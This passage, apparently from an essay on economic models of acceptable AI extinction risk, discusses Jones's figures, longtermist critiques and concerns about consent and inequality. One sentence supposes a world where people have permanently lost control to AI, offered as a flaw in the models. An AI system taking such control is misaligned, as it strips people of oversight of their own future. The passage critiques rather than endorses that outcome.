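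In the simplified one-time choice, counting future people doesn't change the acceptable risk, because they would share the gains as well as the danger. But they have more reason to refuse the gamble if they could become rich without it. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption is 7.1% when people discount the future at a combined 2% a year. At 0.1% a year, it falls to about 0.7%, because ordinary growth would eventually bring most of the same benefits.

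Longer lives can reverse this result. When Jones discounts the future very little and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable extinction risk rises to 91%, because every future generation would live longer. But that figure depends on the death rate otherwise staying at 1% forever. If slower research could produce the same medicine a century later, future generations would gain almost nothing from taking the risk.

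Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that giving enormous weight to the future would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments can't ask for. They would rather rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

The models also include little about how survivors would live. Ruan objects that a goal stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves out agency, relationships and meaning. A world in which people were rich but had permanently lost control to AI would count as a complete success in Jones's calculation.

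None of these models accounts for consent, although people can't opt out of extinction the way a worker can turn down a dangerous job. The risk people would accept also depends on how much they already consume. In the simplified example with γ at 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept a 26% risk to have ten times as much, while someone with twice the average would accept only 6%. The poor therefore have the most to gain, but only if they receive a share of the growth. Someone who would lose their wages to AI and own none of it has no reason to accept any risk, even if average consumption rises tenfold.
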